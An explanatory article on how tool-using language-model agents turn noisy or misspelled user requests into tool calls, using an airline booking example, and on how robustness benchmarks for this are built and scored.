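# Tool-using agents given noisy or misspelled user instructions

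## How a noisy request can spoil a tool call

A tool-using agent is a program, built around a large language model, that acts on other software as well as writing text. When a customer asks an airline's assistant to move a flight, the model turns the request into a *tool call*, a structured instruction made of a tool name and a set of *arguments*, the named values that the tool needs, such as a passenger's name or a booking number. People often write such requests in a hurry. They mistype words, misspell names, get numbers wrong, contradict themselves, leave things out and include irrelevant details. A request with any of these faults is a *noisy request*. The booking system receives only the finished call, so what happens to the booking depends on how the model interpreted the request.

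### From request to call

Developers call the mechanism function calling or tool calling. OpenAI's *function calling* guide breaks it into five steps. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call. The application, not the model, runs the corresponding code. It then sends the output back with an identifier that links it to the call. Finally, the model answers the user or makes another call. A single reply may contain zero, one, or several calls. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes the same process for the Claude models, except that Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers.

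Each entry in the tool list has a name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema, which sets out the arguments, their types and which of them the tool requires. A definition for the airline might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "change_flight",
  "description": "Moves an existing booking to a new departure date.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
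      "passenger_name": {"type": "string", "description": "Name as on the ticket"},
      "booking_number": {"type": "string", "description": "Five digits"},
      "new_date": {"type": "string", "description": "New date, YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["passenger_name", "booking_number", "new_date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The model reads these definitions as text, in the same prompt as the customer's message. It compares the request with the names and descriptions, picks a tool, and fills each argument from what the customer wrote, a step that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, call slot filling. A correct call, slightly simplified, would be:

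```json
{
  "name": "change_flight",
  "arguments": {
    "passenger_name": "John Smith",
    "booking_number": "48213",
    "new_date": "2026-12-03"
  }
}
```

A tool call is right only if every part of it is right, so one wrong digit in an argument spoils it even if the model chose the right tool. Models lose some accuracy at each step even without added noise. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scored the steps cumulatively on 105 clean cases. GPT-4 picked the right tool in 80% of them, the right tool and set of arguments in 52%, and the right tool, arguments and values in 40%. GPT-4 is an old model, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but they show how errors accumulate across the steps.

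### A request with several things wrong

Suppose a customer types "chnage my flght, Jonh Smiht, booking 48231, to 3/12". He is John Smith, his booking number is 48213, and he wants to fly on 3 December 2026.

*Surface noise* means typos or rewording that leave the intended tool call recoverable from the request. For example, "chnage my flght" still points to `change_flight`, because the misspelled words only help the model find the tool and don't have to appear in an argument. The test set in *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar request to "find teh type of gene mutaiton" for a genetic variant with the identifier rs6034464. The identifier is intact, so the typos don't change the correct call.

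"Jonh Smiht" is an example of *value corruption*, an error in a name, number, date or identifier that the call needs. The repair is easy to guess, but the only evidence for it is that John and Smith are common names and the typed versions are not. If the passenger does spell his name Jonh, the repair replaces a correct name with a wrong one, which is *over-correction*.

The booking number has also been corrupted, from 48213 to 48231. The wrong number still has the five digits the tool expects, and nothing else in the message hints at the right one. An agent can therefore discover the error only by checking the airline's records or by asking the customer to check his confirmation email.

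The date is a different problem because "3/12" is correctly written but ambiguous. A British reader takes it as 3 December and an American as 12 March, whereas "3/25" would have only one valid reading. The customer also left out the year, which the tool needs, so the agent will have to infer it from the current date. This is a mild case of *missing information*, where the request lacks a required argument. A message that ended after the booking number would be a clearer case.

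Contradictions and irrelevant details can do similar damage. In 2026, 3 December is a Thursday, so if the customer writes "Friday 3 December", the agent cannot determine whether the weekday or the number is wrong. If he adds that his sister arrives on the 9th, the agent could mistakenly use that date as the argument.

### Noise that does not come from the user

Research on robust tool use covers many problems besides users' mistakes, and the results are easy to mix up. Zhou and colleagues test four sources of trouble: the text that the agent reads, the set of tools on offer (which may include two tools with the same name), misleading claims about a tool's cost or speed, and failures while the tool runs, such as a server timing out or rejecting the agent's credentials. Only the first includes anything the user wrote, and it groups typos and rewordings of the request with rewordings of the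 tool descriptions. How a noisy request affects a tool call is a separate question from what the tool does after it receives a correct call.

RoTBench is the most likely source of confusion, because Ye and colleagues misspelled the names of tools and parameters but not the user's requests. In one case, a tool was listed as `predOict_aTge`. GPT models chose the correct tool but changed its name to `predict_age`, and the call failed because no tool had that name. Ye and colleagues attribute about a third of GPT-3.5-turbo's tool-selection errors under mild noise, and 29% of GPT-4's, to this kind of correction. Developers do not control how customers type, but they normally control the names and descriptions of their own tools. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor therefore object that such tests give limited evidence about deployed agents.

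The finding is still relevant to user noise, because the habit of correcting strings that ruined the tool label also helps an agent read "chnage" as "change". A word in a sentence can be corrected, but an identifier has to match character for character. Tool arguments include both kinds of string, so an agent usually needs to fix a misspelled city but has to copy a booking code as written, even if it looks odd.

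### What the agent may do

Eight outcomes are possible, and several can occur together. One call might contain a repaired name, a wrongly copied number and a guessed date.

| Outcome | With the flight request | Would a check against the tool list and schema stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Right call | John Smith, 48213, 2026-12-03 | Nothing to stop |
| Wrong tool | The agent cancels the booking instead | No, if the arguments fit that tool |
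| Invented tool name | It calls `chnage_flight` | Yes |
| Wrong value copied | It passes on 48231 | No |
| Value repaired | It turns "Jonh Smiht" into "John Smith" | No |
| Value invented | The customer gives no date and it fills one in | No |
| No call | It answers in prose and changes nothing | Nothing to check |
| Clarifying question | It asks whether he means 3 December or 12 March | Nothing to check |

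*TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the source of much of the vocabulary for faulty calls, sorts errors into seven types: too few calls, a wrong argument value, a wrong argument name, a wrong argument type, a repeated call, a wrong function name and an invalid format. These types describe the faulty call but not its cause. "Incorrect argument value" covers both a model that looked up workplace jokes for a user who had asked for food jokes and a call that left out a required argument. It would also cover 48231, where the customer made the mistake and the agent copied it faithfully. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, likewise distinguishes errors in an agent's output from gaps in the instruction that made them likely. Judging how an agent copes with noise requires describing both.

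"No call" also covers several different behaviours. *When2Call* (2025), a test of whether models know when to use a tool, distinguishes four behaviours: answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, and stating that the request is beyond the agent's means. All of its questions need a tool, so any direct answer is made up. Telling John Smith that his flight has changed without making a call would be far worse than admitting failure.

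The last column of the table shows why corrupted values are a problem in practice. Software can catch errors of form without understanding what a call means. The resolver in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) rejects calls to tools that are not in its register, then rejects calls with undeclared or missing arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic offer a "strict" setting that holds calls to the schema, and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends it as the fix for invented parameters. None of these checks catches a well-formed value that is wrong. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing tool calls, uses "syntactic" for errors of form and "semantic" for calls that fit the schema but have an unsuitable value, such as an implausible one. A plausible wrong value such as 48231 is even harder to catch.

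Spoken requests give some idea of how often failures come from wrong argument values. *From Text to Voice* (2026) sorts the failures of voice agents by type and counts misheard content, which is comparable to a typo in a written request, as an argument-value error. On one set of conversations, these errors were the largest category, at 57.2% of failures for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and 54.3% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. The category also includes values that the model heard correctly and then got wrong, so the share due to noise must be smaller.

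### Which outcome to want

When a request contains only surface noise, such as "chnage" for "change", the agent should make the right call without asking the customer about the error, because the question would only waste the customer's time. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's standard of robustness is that the agent should produce an equivalent call whenever a change to the request strictly preserves its meaning.

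That standard no longer works once a value has changed, because the altered message doesn't contain everything the correct call needs. For "Jonh Smiht", the best outcome is probably for the agent to correct the name and either check it against the booking or mention the correction to the customer. A correction the customer never hears about is a *silent guess*, a value that the agent supplies or alters without telling the user, and it is risky even when it turns out to be right.

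The agent should be more careful with the swapped digits. It has no basis for correcting 48231, so it should leave the number as typed, look up the booking before changing anything, and check the name on it against the customer's. If the names differ or no such booking exists, it should go back to the customer. Copying the number is therefore acceptable in a lookup but risky in a change. When the date is ambiguous or missing, the agent should try to settle it from context. For example, if the ticket is valid only until January, the date can't be 12 March. If context doesn't settle the date, the agent should ask a *clarifying question*, which is a question asked before acting to settle a doubtful or missing value.

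Agents do not reliably ask for missing information. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Opus models are much more likely to ask for a missing required value, while its Sonnet models may infer one. In its example, a user asks "What's the weather?" and the model calls the tool for New York. Anthropic is describing its own models and gives no figures, but the description shows that guessing without asking is a known behaviour.

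### When the call changes a record

In the weather case the damage is small. The reply will presumably mention New York, and a user in Leeds will notice and type the name of the right city. In general, a person reads a chat answer before anything else happens, and people are good at skipping over a typo or spotting an answer to the wrong question, so a misunderstanding takes one more message to correct.

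Kokane and colleagues describe tool calls as "particularly brittle" because a slight change to one argument can drastically change a later result. Suppose that the mistaken booking number, 48231, belongs to someone else, and that `change_flight` checks only the number. The agent moves a stranger's flight and tells John Smith that his own flight is now on 3 December. The confirmation sounds right to him, so he and the stranger may not discover the mistake until they get to the airport.

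The tool can catch this kind of error by comparing the name with the booking. If they don't match, it returns an error, so the agent learns that something is wrong and can ask. The same check would reject a correct number accompanied by "Jonh Smiht", so repairing names matters more with the stricter tool. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, such as an order number from an earlier menu, which the code can pass along itself. If a customer has logged in and clicked on his booking, the application could supply 48213 directly, whatever he typed.

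## People's own requests and failures reported from deployed agents

John Smith's message is an invented example with several faults in one line. Developers need to know which faults people make to decide which ones deserve the most effort. Some evidence comes from requests that volunteers wrote for researchers, and some from bug reports that people filed after an agent failed.

### A thousand requests written to order

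Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, recruited ten volunteers who all had a bachelor's degree, good English and some experience with language models. They gave the volunteers 100 real web APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. The APIs came from the ToolBench collection and covered 49 categories, from sports to finance. Each volunteer wrote one request per API, for a total of 1,000. The researchers then picked out the problematic requests by hand and sorted them into four types.

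| Category | What is wrong with the request | Share of problematic requests | Number, if there were 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | It leaves out a detail that the tool needs | 56.0% | 84 |
| Errors | It supplies the detail, but incorrectly | 17.3% | 26 |
| Beyond the tools | No available tool can do what it asks | 15.3% | 23 |
| Several possible referents | Part of it could refer to more than one thing | 11.3% | 17 |

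The numbers in the last column are inferred. Wang and colleagues give the four percentages but not the total number of problematic requests, and 150 is the smallest total that produces all four after rounding. Totals of 248 and 300 would also fit. If the total was 150, then 15% of the thousand requests were problematic and 2.6% contained an error. If it was 300, both figures double. The collection therefore shows the relative share of each type of problem, but not how common problems were overall.

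Missing information was about three times as common as errors. A typical example is "Set an alarm to wake me up", which doesn't give a time. Requests that could refer to several things are similar to the "3/12" problem. A request that the tools can't fulfill may be well written, so it isn't really noise. Excluding those requests, about four in five problematic requests were incomplete or ambiguous, and one in five contained an error.

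There is no category for surface noise, presumably because the researchers were looking for faults that could stop a model from making the right call. The percentages therefore don't measure how often people misspell ordinary words.

### What the volunteers can tell us about customers

The figure for missing information is probably the most reliable of the four, because anyone can check a request against a tool's required arguments. It also shows that people leave out necessary details without a researcher deleting them. The volunteers did this even though they had the APIs in front of them. Customers never see the required arguments, so they may leave out more.

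However, the volunteers wrote isolated messages, and some requests that lack information in isolation would be complete in use. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about today's weather without naming a place. A weather assistant on a phone could take the place from the phone's location, and an airline's assistant could find the booking from the customer's login. Someone writing an eightieth request for an API they will never use might also well leave out details, whereas a customer who wants to fly on a particular day has a reason to mention it.

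The figure for errors, 17.3%, is probably too low as an estimate of how many faulty customer requests contain a wrong value, though the collection gives no way to say by how much. Many wrong values can't be detected from the request alone. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to log in to Twitter and supplies an account name and password, either of which might contain a typo. A person sorting requests by eye could spot an impossible date such as 31 February, but not a wrong password or two swapped digits in a booking number. The volunteers also presumably made up many of their account names and order numbers, and a made-up value has no correct version to get wrong. A customer copying a real booking number from an email could miscopy it.

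People can disagree about whether a request is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues count a request for the director of *The Matrix* as ambiguous because the title has several versions. Most people would take it to mean the 1999 film, and many would find a clarifying question tiresome. The researchers do not report how often two people sorting the same request agreed, so it is unclear how many requests in this category were borderline.

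The sample is also small. If 26 of 150 problematic requests contained errors, a simple 95% confidence interval for that share is about 12% to 24%. The true uncertainty is larger, because only ten people wrote the requests and each person's habits could recur across a hundred of them. The design also gives every API equal weight, while a company's agent might make most of its calls to two or three tools.

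Wang and colleagues describe the requests as real-world instructions. That is fair in that people wrote them for working APIs, but nobody was waiting for the results. The researchers then used the four categories to build a test, NoisyToolBench, by altering 200 clean requests by hand, so the test does not use the volunteers' own wording.

### A typo that ended up in a tool name

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can report a software failure by filing a public bug report, known as an issue. Zhou and colleagues link each of their 22 perturbations to at least one such issue or to published research. Two of the issues concern the wording of a user's request, and both come from LlamaIndex, an open-source framework for building agents that work with documents.

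In issue 7170, from 2023, a user misspelled a word that was also part of a tool's name, and the model copied the misspelling into its tool call. The dispatcher, the code that finds and runs the requested tool, had no tool of that name and crashed. Zhou and colleagues give the change as `occra_information` to `occrra_information` in one passage and "occrra" to "occcra" in another, so the exact strings are uncertain, but the failure is the same.

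A LlamaIndex user called Wyrine posted an error log on the framework's community site that shows how such a crash happens. The agent passes the tool name from the model's call to a function named `get_function_by_name`, which raises an error if no tool matches. The program then stops unless the application catches the error.

Wyrine had more than 30 tools and complained that the model usually found the right one but sometimes got its name slightly wrong. The complaint didn't mention typos in the request, so the model may make this mistake without one, and a wrong tool name after a misspelled request could be a coincidence. In issue 7170, the typo is still the likely cause because the same misspelling appeared in both the request and the tool name.

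A model that can read "chnage" as "change" may have copied this typo because "occra" isn't an ordinary word. "Change" appears very often in training data, so the model can recover the usual spelling. For "occra" it had only the two spellings in its prompt, one from the tool list and one from the user, and it used the wrong one. This is the reverse of the RoTBench failure, where GPT models corrected a tool name they should have copied.

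Zhou and colleagues based their typo test on this issue, but the test would probably not reproduce it. Their prompt for generating typos forbids changes to proper nouns and technical terms, and "occra" looks like one of these.

This failure is fairly benign. No tool ran, so no record changed, and the developer got an error message that identified the problem. An application can catch the error and send it back to the model with the valid tool names, so the model can try to correct itself before the user notices.

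### A request for a summary that went to a search tool

In issue 16757, from 2024, a user asked an agent to "summarise the document". The agent had the right tool, `list_doc`, but used a search tool called `vector_doc` instead. A vector search retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the query, whereas a summary needs the whole document, which `list_doc` presumably reads from start to finish. A user in this position could receive a fluent summary of a few passages and have no way of knowing that the rest was missing.

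LlamaIndex's documentation describes a router, a component that makes this kind of choice, including whether to summarise or search. One version lists the options as text in the prompt and asks the model to pick. Another passes them as schemas to a model that supports function calling. In both versions, poor wording in the request or the tool descriptions can send the request to the wrong option. The agent in issue 16757 had to make the same choice, though it may not have used this router.

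Zhou and colleagues present the issue as a rephrased request that went to the wrong tool. Their summary gives the wording that failed but no earlier wording that worked, so it is hard to attribute the failure to the rephrasing.

An agent's choice of tool can also vary when the wording stays the same. In *Not stable tool usage from query engine*, a post on a DeepLearning.AI forum, a user asked "How do agents share information with other agents?" several times and saw the agent switch between two query engines. To show that a rewording caused a wrong choice, a developer would therefore have to send both versions repeatedly and compare how often each failed.

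The remedy for issue 16757 was to edit the tool descriptions, which suggests that they hadn't distinguished the two tools clearly enough. Zhou and colleagues also cite the issue as evidence that rewording a tool's description changes which tool a model picks. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) studied this effect across 17 models, and Zhou and colleagues cite it for a tenfold difference in how often models used a tool. A developer who sees a clear request such as "Summarise the document" go to the wrong tool should probably reread the descriptions before blaming the user.

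### How far bug reports can be trusted

Most of the other issues in the collection began with a developer's mistake or a failing service. In a tool server for searching Grafana Loki logs, the description of a time argument gave "1h ago" as the default. Agents sent that value, and the server rejected it because it accepted only other formats, such as "-1h". In tau-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, a tool described as finding direct flights found flights with one stop. A customer who asked for a direct flight and was offered one with a stop would reasonably conclude that the agent had misread the request. Complaints about misunderstood requests are therefore a poor measure of noise in users' instructions unless someone traces each one to its cause.

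Zhou and colleagues went back to every issue they cited and dropped two that turned out to describe something else, including one about a faulty scoring program that they had first cited as a case of reworded tool descriptions. This check makes it more likely that the reported failures really happened, but not that the issues reflect how often they happen. The researchers were looking for an example of each type, so finding one issue about a typo and one about a server timeout doesn't mean that typos and timeouts are equally common. There is also no count of the requests that went through without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

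Issue reports also come from a particular group of people. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), an empirical study of such reports, notes that users of open-source agents often report bugs on the projects' GitHub pages. Many of those users are presumably developers, who can tell when the *harness*, the code that runs the agent and dispatches its tool calls, has broken. A customer using an airline's agent would complain to the airline instead.

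Crashes probably also generate more reports than quiet mistakes do. The bug in issue 7170 stopped a program and produced an error message that someone could paste into a report. A customer's wrong booking number is not a software fault, so the airline has no bug to report to the makers of the framework. None of the issues that Zhou and colleagues list involves a customer's misspelled name or wrong booking number. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because their list of perturbations doesn't include corrupted values and they had no reason to look for them.

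### Counting wrong values in real traffic

The volunteers' requests and the GitHub issues don't show how often customers misspell names or give wrong numbers. A company could estimate this from its own logs, but it would need to know what each customer meant as well as what they typed. Customers sometimes reveal what they meant by correcting themselves later in the conversation. For example, if a lookup for 48231 fails and the customer then writes "sorry, 48213", the first number was almost certainly a typo.

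A count based on such corrections would be too low because it would miss customers who gave up after the failed lookup, as well as the more dangerous case in which 48231 belongs to another passenger and the lookup succeeds. Checking names against bookings would catch some of these wrong-passenger lookups but would also flag correct numbers sent with a misspelled name. Counting failed lookups alone would overcount, because a lookup can also fail when the model miscopies a correct number or the booking has expired. To separate those causes, the company would have to keep the customer's original message alongside the tool call and compare the two.

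## How tests with altered requests are built and scored

Researchers can start with a clean request whose correct tool call they already know, alter the request, and check whether the agent still makes that call. They then don't have to work out what each user meant, as a company does when it counts wrong values in its own logs. Each deliberate change is a *perturbation*. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered requests that the agent handles correctly. The *robustness drop* is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the altered versions of the same requests, in percentage points.

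A ten-point drop in score can overstate how many requests the agent misread, because the edits may have made some requests impossible to answer or the scoring program may have rejected correct tool calls. To interpret a drop, readers need to know how the researchers built and scored the test.

### From a clean request to a matched pair

Researchers often take clean requests from existing benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues took 199 from five benchmarks, keeping only single-message requests with exactly one correct call. Without that condition, an agent could lose marks for a reasonable call even on the unaltered request.

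Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, wrote 40 small tools, for jobs such as weather, email and calendars, that always return the same output for the same arguments. They made their own requests by filling templates with specific values, ran the correct call for each request, and kept only those whose call produced the expected result. This check removes requests whose stored answer is wrong, and using their own tools means no outside service can change its answers during the test. However, requests made from templates are probably tidier than what customers type.

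Researchers then alter the requests, either by rule or with a language model. A rule such as "swap two neighbouring letters in every tenth word" takes little computing power and is easy to repeat. If the rule involves chance, researchers can fix the *seed*, the number that starts the random choices, so that anyone can regenerate the same typos. A language model can reword a whole sentence, which a simple rule can't do, but its output varies and it may not follow instructions. When Zhou and colleagues asked for typos, stronger models tended to correct them silently or refuse to add them. They therefore used an older model, gpt-4o-mini, for the typos and gpt-5-mini for the rewording. Their typos are one model's imitation of human typing and may differ from the mistakes people make.

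Someone has to check that the altered request still requires the same tool call. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor had a model rephrase 200 requests, and one author read 50 of the results and found no changes in meaning. However, finding no errors in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

Finally, the researchers run both versions of each request through the same agent with the same tools and settings. Some answers would change even without an edit, and Zhou and colleagues reduced this by setting the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose because it changes the behaviour under study, and recommends running each question several times and averaging the scores. Researchers can also run the clean requests twice and count how many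 answers change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a control, comparing two samples from the same model.

### What counts as a typo

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software library of 68 text perturbations in 11 families, each with a name and a fixed definition. Each call applies one edit, and a researcher who wants two applies them one after the other. The rule-based edits always give the same result for the same text and seed. Tran built the library because researchers usually write their own edits for each paper, so "typos" in one paper may not be the same edit as "typos" in another.

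The library itself has three entries that a paper could reasonably call typos:

| Entry | What it does |
|---|---|
| `typos` | Adds character-level errors to words |
| `realistic_typos` | Imitates human typing, with keyboard slips, common misspellings, swapped or doubled letters and missing spaces |
| `typo_paraphrase` | Has a language model rewrite the text with natural-looking typos |

The last of these can change wording as well as spelling, so an agent might do badly on it because of either.

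The result depends on the kind of edit. Tran gives early figures for 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. On average, `realistic_typos` lowered the models' accuracy by 2.3 points, and stretched words ("Which isss aaaa renewable resource?") lowered it by 1.9. Swapping easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", lowered it by 0.9 points, and doubling some of the spaces lowered it by 0.3. The models weren't calling tools, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to agents. The choice of edit can also change which model looks better. Tran cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

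The error rate also affects the results. Zheng and colleagues apply each of their edits at light, medium and heavy strength and average accuracy over the three, so the drop they report depends partly on how much they alter the text at the heavy setting. Researchers also have to decide whether to set the rate per request or per character. One typo per request changes a five-word message more than a long one, whereas a fixed rate per character gives long messages more typos.

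Setting an error rate per character also raises the question of whether to protect names and numbers. Suppose a program changes each character with a probability of 5%, and every request contains a five-digit booking number. The number survives intact in about 77% of requests (0.95⁵). In the other 23%, the agent receives a wrong booking number and cannot work out the stored call from the text alone. Even an agent that handled misspelled words perfectly would therefore score about 23 points lower than on the unaltered requests, but its score would not drop if the program left digits unchanged.

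Leaving names and numbers unaltered gives a cleaner measure of surface noise, but the test then can't measure how an agent handles a misspelled name like "Jonh Smiht" or a mistyped number like 48231. Researchers who want to study both should report the results separately, because a single average would combine requests the agent should have understood with requests that nobody could have understood.

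Some edits change a value in ways that are easy to miss. The library's `number_format` edit turns 1000 into 1,000, so it could turn the booking number 48213 into 48,213. Its `date_unit` edit rewrites dates in another format, and `homoglyph` replaces letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а". Tran classes all of these as preserving meaning, which is reasonable for a quiz question, but a booking system may reject an identifier containing a comma or a Cyrillic letter.

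Tran used a language model to judge whether 313 pairs of texts, each an original and its altered version, meant the same. A separate measure of how many characters had changed guarded against high scores for texts that had barely changed. The model judged that the meaning was preserved in 100% of pairs from the family that includes the date edit, and in 74% from the family that includes `typos` and `realistic_typos`. All the pairs came from only six original texts, and Tran warns against reading the scores as a validated ranking of the edits. For an agent test, the checker should also have the tool's schema and confirm that the altered request still leads to the same argument values.

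### Calculating the drop

Comparing the two versions of each request gives four possible results. The agent can be right on both, wrong on both, right only on the clean version, or right only on the noisy one. Let *b* be the share of requests lost under noise (right when clean, wrong when noisy) and *c* the share gained (wrong when clean, right when noisy). The requests with the same result on both versions cancel out, so

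drop = *b* − *c*

Even a perfectly run test has only a sample of the requests people might make, so the drop needs a margin of error. To find it, score each pair 1 if the agent lost it, −1 if it gained it and 0 otherwise. The average score is *b* − *c* and the average squared score is *b* + *c*. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing by the number of requests, *n*, and taking the square root gives the standard error:

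standard error = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*)

This is the paired formula Miller recommends, applied to answers that are either right or wrong. The only difference is that Miller divides by *n* − 1 at one step, which has almost no effect here. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

The following figures are hypothetical:

| Lost (*b*) | Gained (*c*) | Requests (*n*) | Drop | 95% margin |
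|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | 199 | 5 points | ±4.6 points |
| 8% | 3% | 2,501 | 5 points | ±1.3 points |
| 20% | 15% | 199 | 5 points | ±8.2 points |

With 199 requests, the first agent's true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 9.6 points, so the test shows little more than that noise probably did some harm. Narrowing the margin of error to two points either way would take about 1,030 requests. The agent in the last row has the same five-point drop, but its estimate is much less certain because noise changed its result on 35% of the requests, compared with 11% for the first agent.

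The drop in accuracy alone hides these changes. Tran reports that swapping confused words left every model's accuracy almost the same, yet around fifty answers changed on each model. Gains on other requests don't help a customer whose request failed, so a paper should report *b* and *c* as well as the difference between them. Few published results include *b* and *c*.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise because both versions of a request share its difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares the unpaired method to judging two students by exams from different years, where one might do better because the questions were easier. If the first agent in the table scored 70% on the clean requests and 65% on the noisy ones, treating these as results from two unrelated sets of 199 requests would give a margin of error on the difference of ±9.2 points instead of ±4.6.

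Zhou and colleagues appear to have used the wider, unpaired margins for their drops. They report margins of ±6.3 points on the clean accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini and ±7.1 points on its drop across four kinds of rewording and typos. The second figure is close to what an unpaired calculation would give. A paired analysis of the same answers would probably give narrower margins and might detect small drops that the published analysis can't.

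Testing several altered versions of each request can make the margin of error too narrow. Four misspelled versions of each of 199 requests make 796 pairs, but an agent that does poorly on one version of a request will often do poorly on the other three. Miller gives a correction for such clusters and shows that, on one set of reading questions grouped by passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. When measuring a drop in performance, a simple remedy is to average the results for each original request and treat each average as one observation.

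Instances that share a tool can also form a cluster. Zheng and colleagues report 15,456 test instances, or 2,208 for each of seven models. The instances use only 16 tools, so each model has an average of 138 instances per tool. A model that misunderstood one tool could fail more than a hundred instances for the same reason, so the large total makes the test look more precise than it is.

### Two hundred rephrased requests

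A spring 2025 study by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor shows how the scoring method can produce a large drop in agents' scores even when the agents may have done little wrong. They took 200 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by how accurately they call tools. For each request, the leaderboard stores the correct tool and a list of accepted values for each argument.

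The researchers told a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to rephrase the requests without changing their meaning or any numbers and names. For example, it turned a question about a $200,000 property with "an annual depreciation rate of 3%" into one about a $200,000 asset that "loses 3 percent of its worth each year". The researchers then gave both versions to nine agents, each a different model that ranked well on the leaderboard in January 2025.

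| Agent | Original requests | Rephrased requests | Drop in points | Relative fall, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 17.5 | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 16.0 | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (doubtful) | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 14.0 | 15% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 13.5 | 15% |
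| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13.0 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 12.5 | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 7.0 | 8% |

The last column gives the drop as a percentage of the original accuracy, so it is slightly larger than the drop in points. The row for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a mistake, because a drop from 92.5% to 76.5% is about 17%, not 11%. Haiku's accuracies are also identical to GPT-4o mini's, including one from a separate experiment with more tools, so someone may have copied them from the wrong row. If the 11% and the original accuracy are right, Haiku's accuracy on the rephrased requests was about 82%. The overall range of 8% to 19% doesn't depend on this row.

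Chance can't explain drops this large. The paper doesn't report *b* and *c*, but the accuracies limit what they can be. Llama 3.1 70B got only 3.5% of the original requests wrong, so at most 3.5% can have gone from wrong to right. Depending on that share, the 95% margin of error on its 14-point drop is between 4.8 and 6.0 points.

The scoring better explains the errors. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70 to 90% of them came from argument values that didn't match the stored list of accepted answers. One request asked for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days, and the rephrased version said "Miami,FL". The agents gave "Miami, FL" as the location. The stored list had "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", so the scorer marked the call wrong, though it would have accepted "FL", which doesn't name a city. The rephrasing model had changed the name's spelling but not its meaning,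 so a person checking for changes in meaning would have had no reason to object.

The researchers conclude that most of the failures reflect the scoring, not the agents' sensitivity to wording. The size of the real drop in accuracy depends on how many of the mismatched values were acceptable. Llama 3.1 70B failed 7 of the 200 original requests and 35 of the rephrased ones. If 70 to 90% of those 35 failures were value mismatches, about 25 to 31 calls failed for that reason. If all of them were acceptable variants like "Miami, FL", only 4 to 10 real failures would remain, and the drop would almost disappear. If only half were acceptable, the drop would still be 6 to 8 percentage points.

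The paper doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth, because a value mismatch can also be a real error, such as the wrong city. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest a more lenient scoring method but leave testing it to future work. Their 8 to 19% figure is therefore better evidence about the leaderboard's scoring than about how badly rewording affects agents.

A second experiment in the same study gives the conclusion some support. The researchers kept the original wording but added related tools, which raised the average number available from 2.7 to 5.6. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 8% in relative terms. Agents could still copy "Miami, Florida" from the request, so their answers still matched the stored lists. The failures included real mistakes, such as looking up the whole Premier League table when the user asked for Manchester United's ranking.

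### Four ways to score a call

*Exact-match scoring* marks a call correct only if its tool and argument values match a stored list of accepted answers. The leaderboard's version splits the call into parts and compares them with the reference. *Notation Matters* (2026) notes that this avoids the cost and variability of using a language model as a judge. Other methods compare the meanings of the values, use a model as a judge, or run the call and check its effect on the database. These methods differ most when a value is almost right or is written differently from the reference.

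| Method | "Miami, FL" when the list has "Miami, Florida" | 48231 when the answer is 48213 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejects it | Rejects it | Fails good calls |
| Semantic match | Probably accepts it | May accept it | Passes near misses |
| Model as judge | Could go either way | Should reject it, but may not | Gives inconsistent verdicts |
| Final database state | Has nothing to compare, since a weather lookup changes no record | Rejects it if the agent changed the wrong booking | Misses faulty lookups |

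Exact match is a particular problem for robustness tests because it tends to reject more correct calls on reworded requests than on clean ones. The people who wrote the accepted answers worked from the clean request, so their list usually includes its wording. Suppose the scorer rejects 2% of correct calls on clean requests and 12% on reworded ones. A perfect agent would then show a ten-point drop. If the scorer rejected 12% on both, the agent would score lower overall but show no drop.

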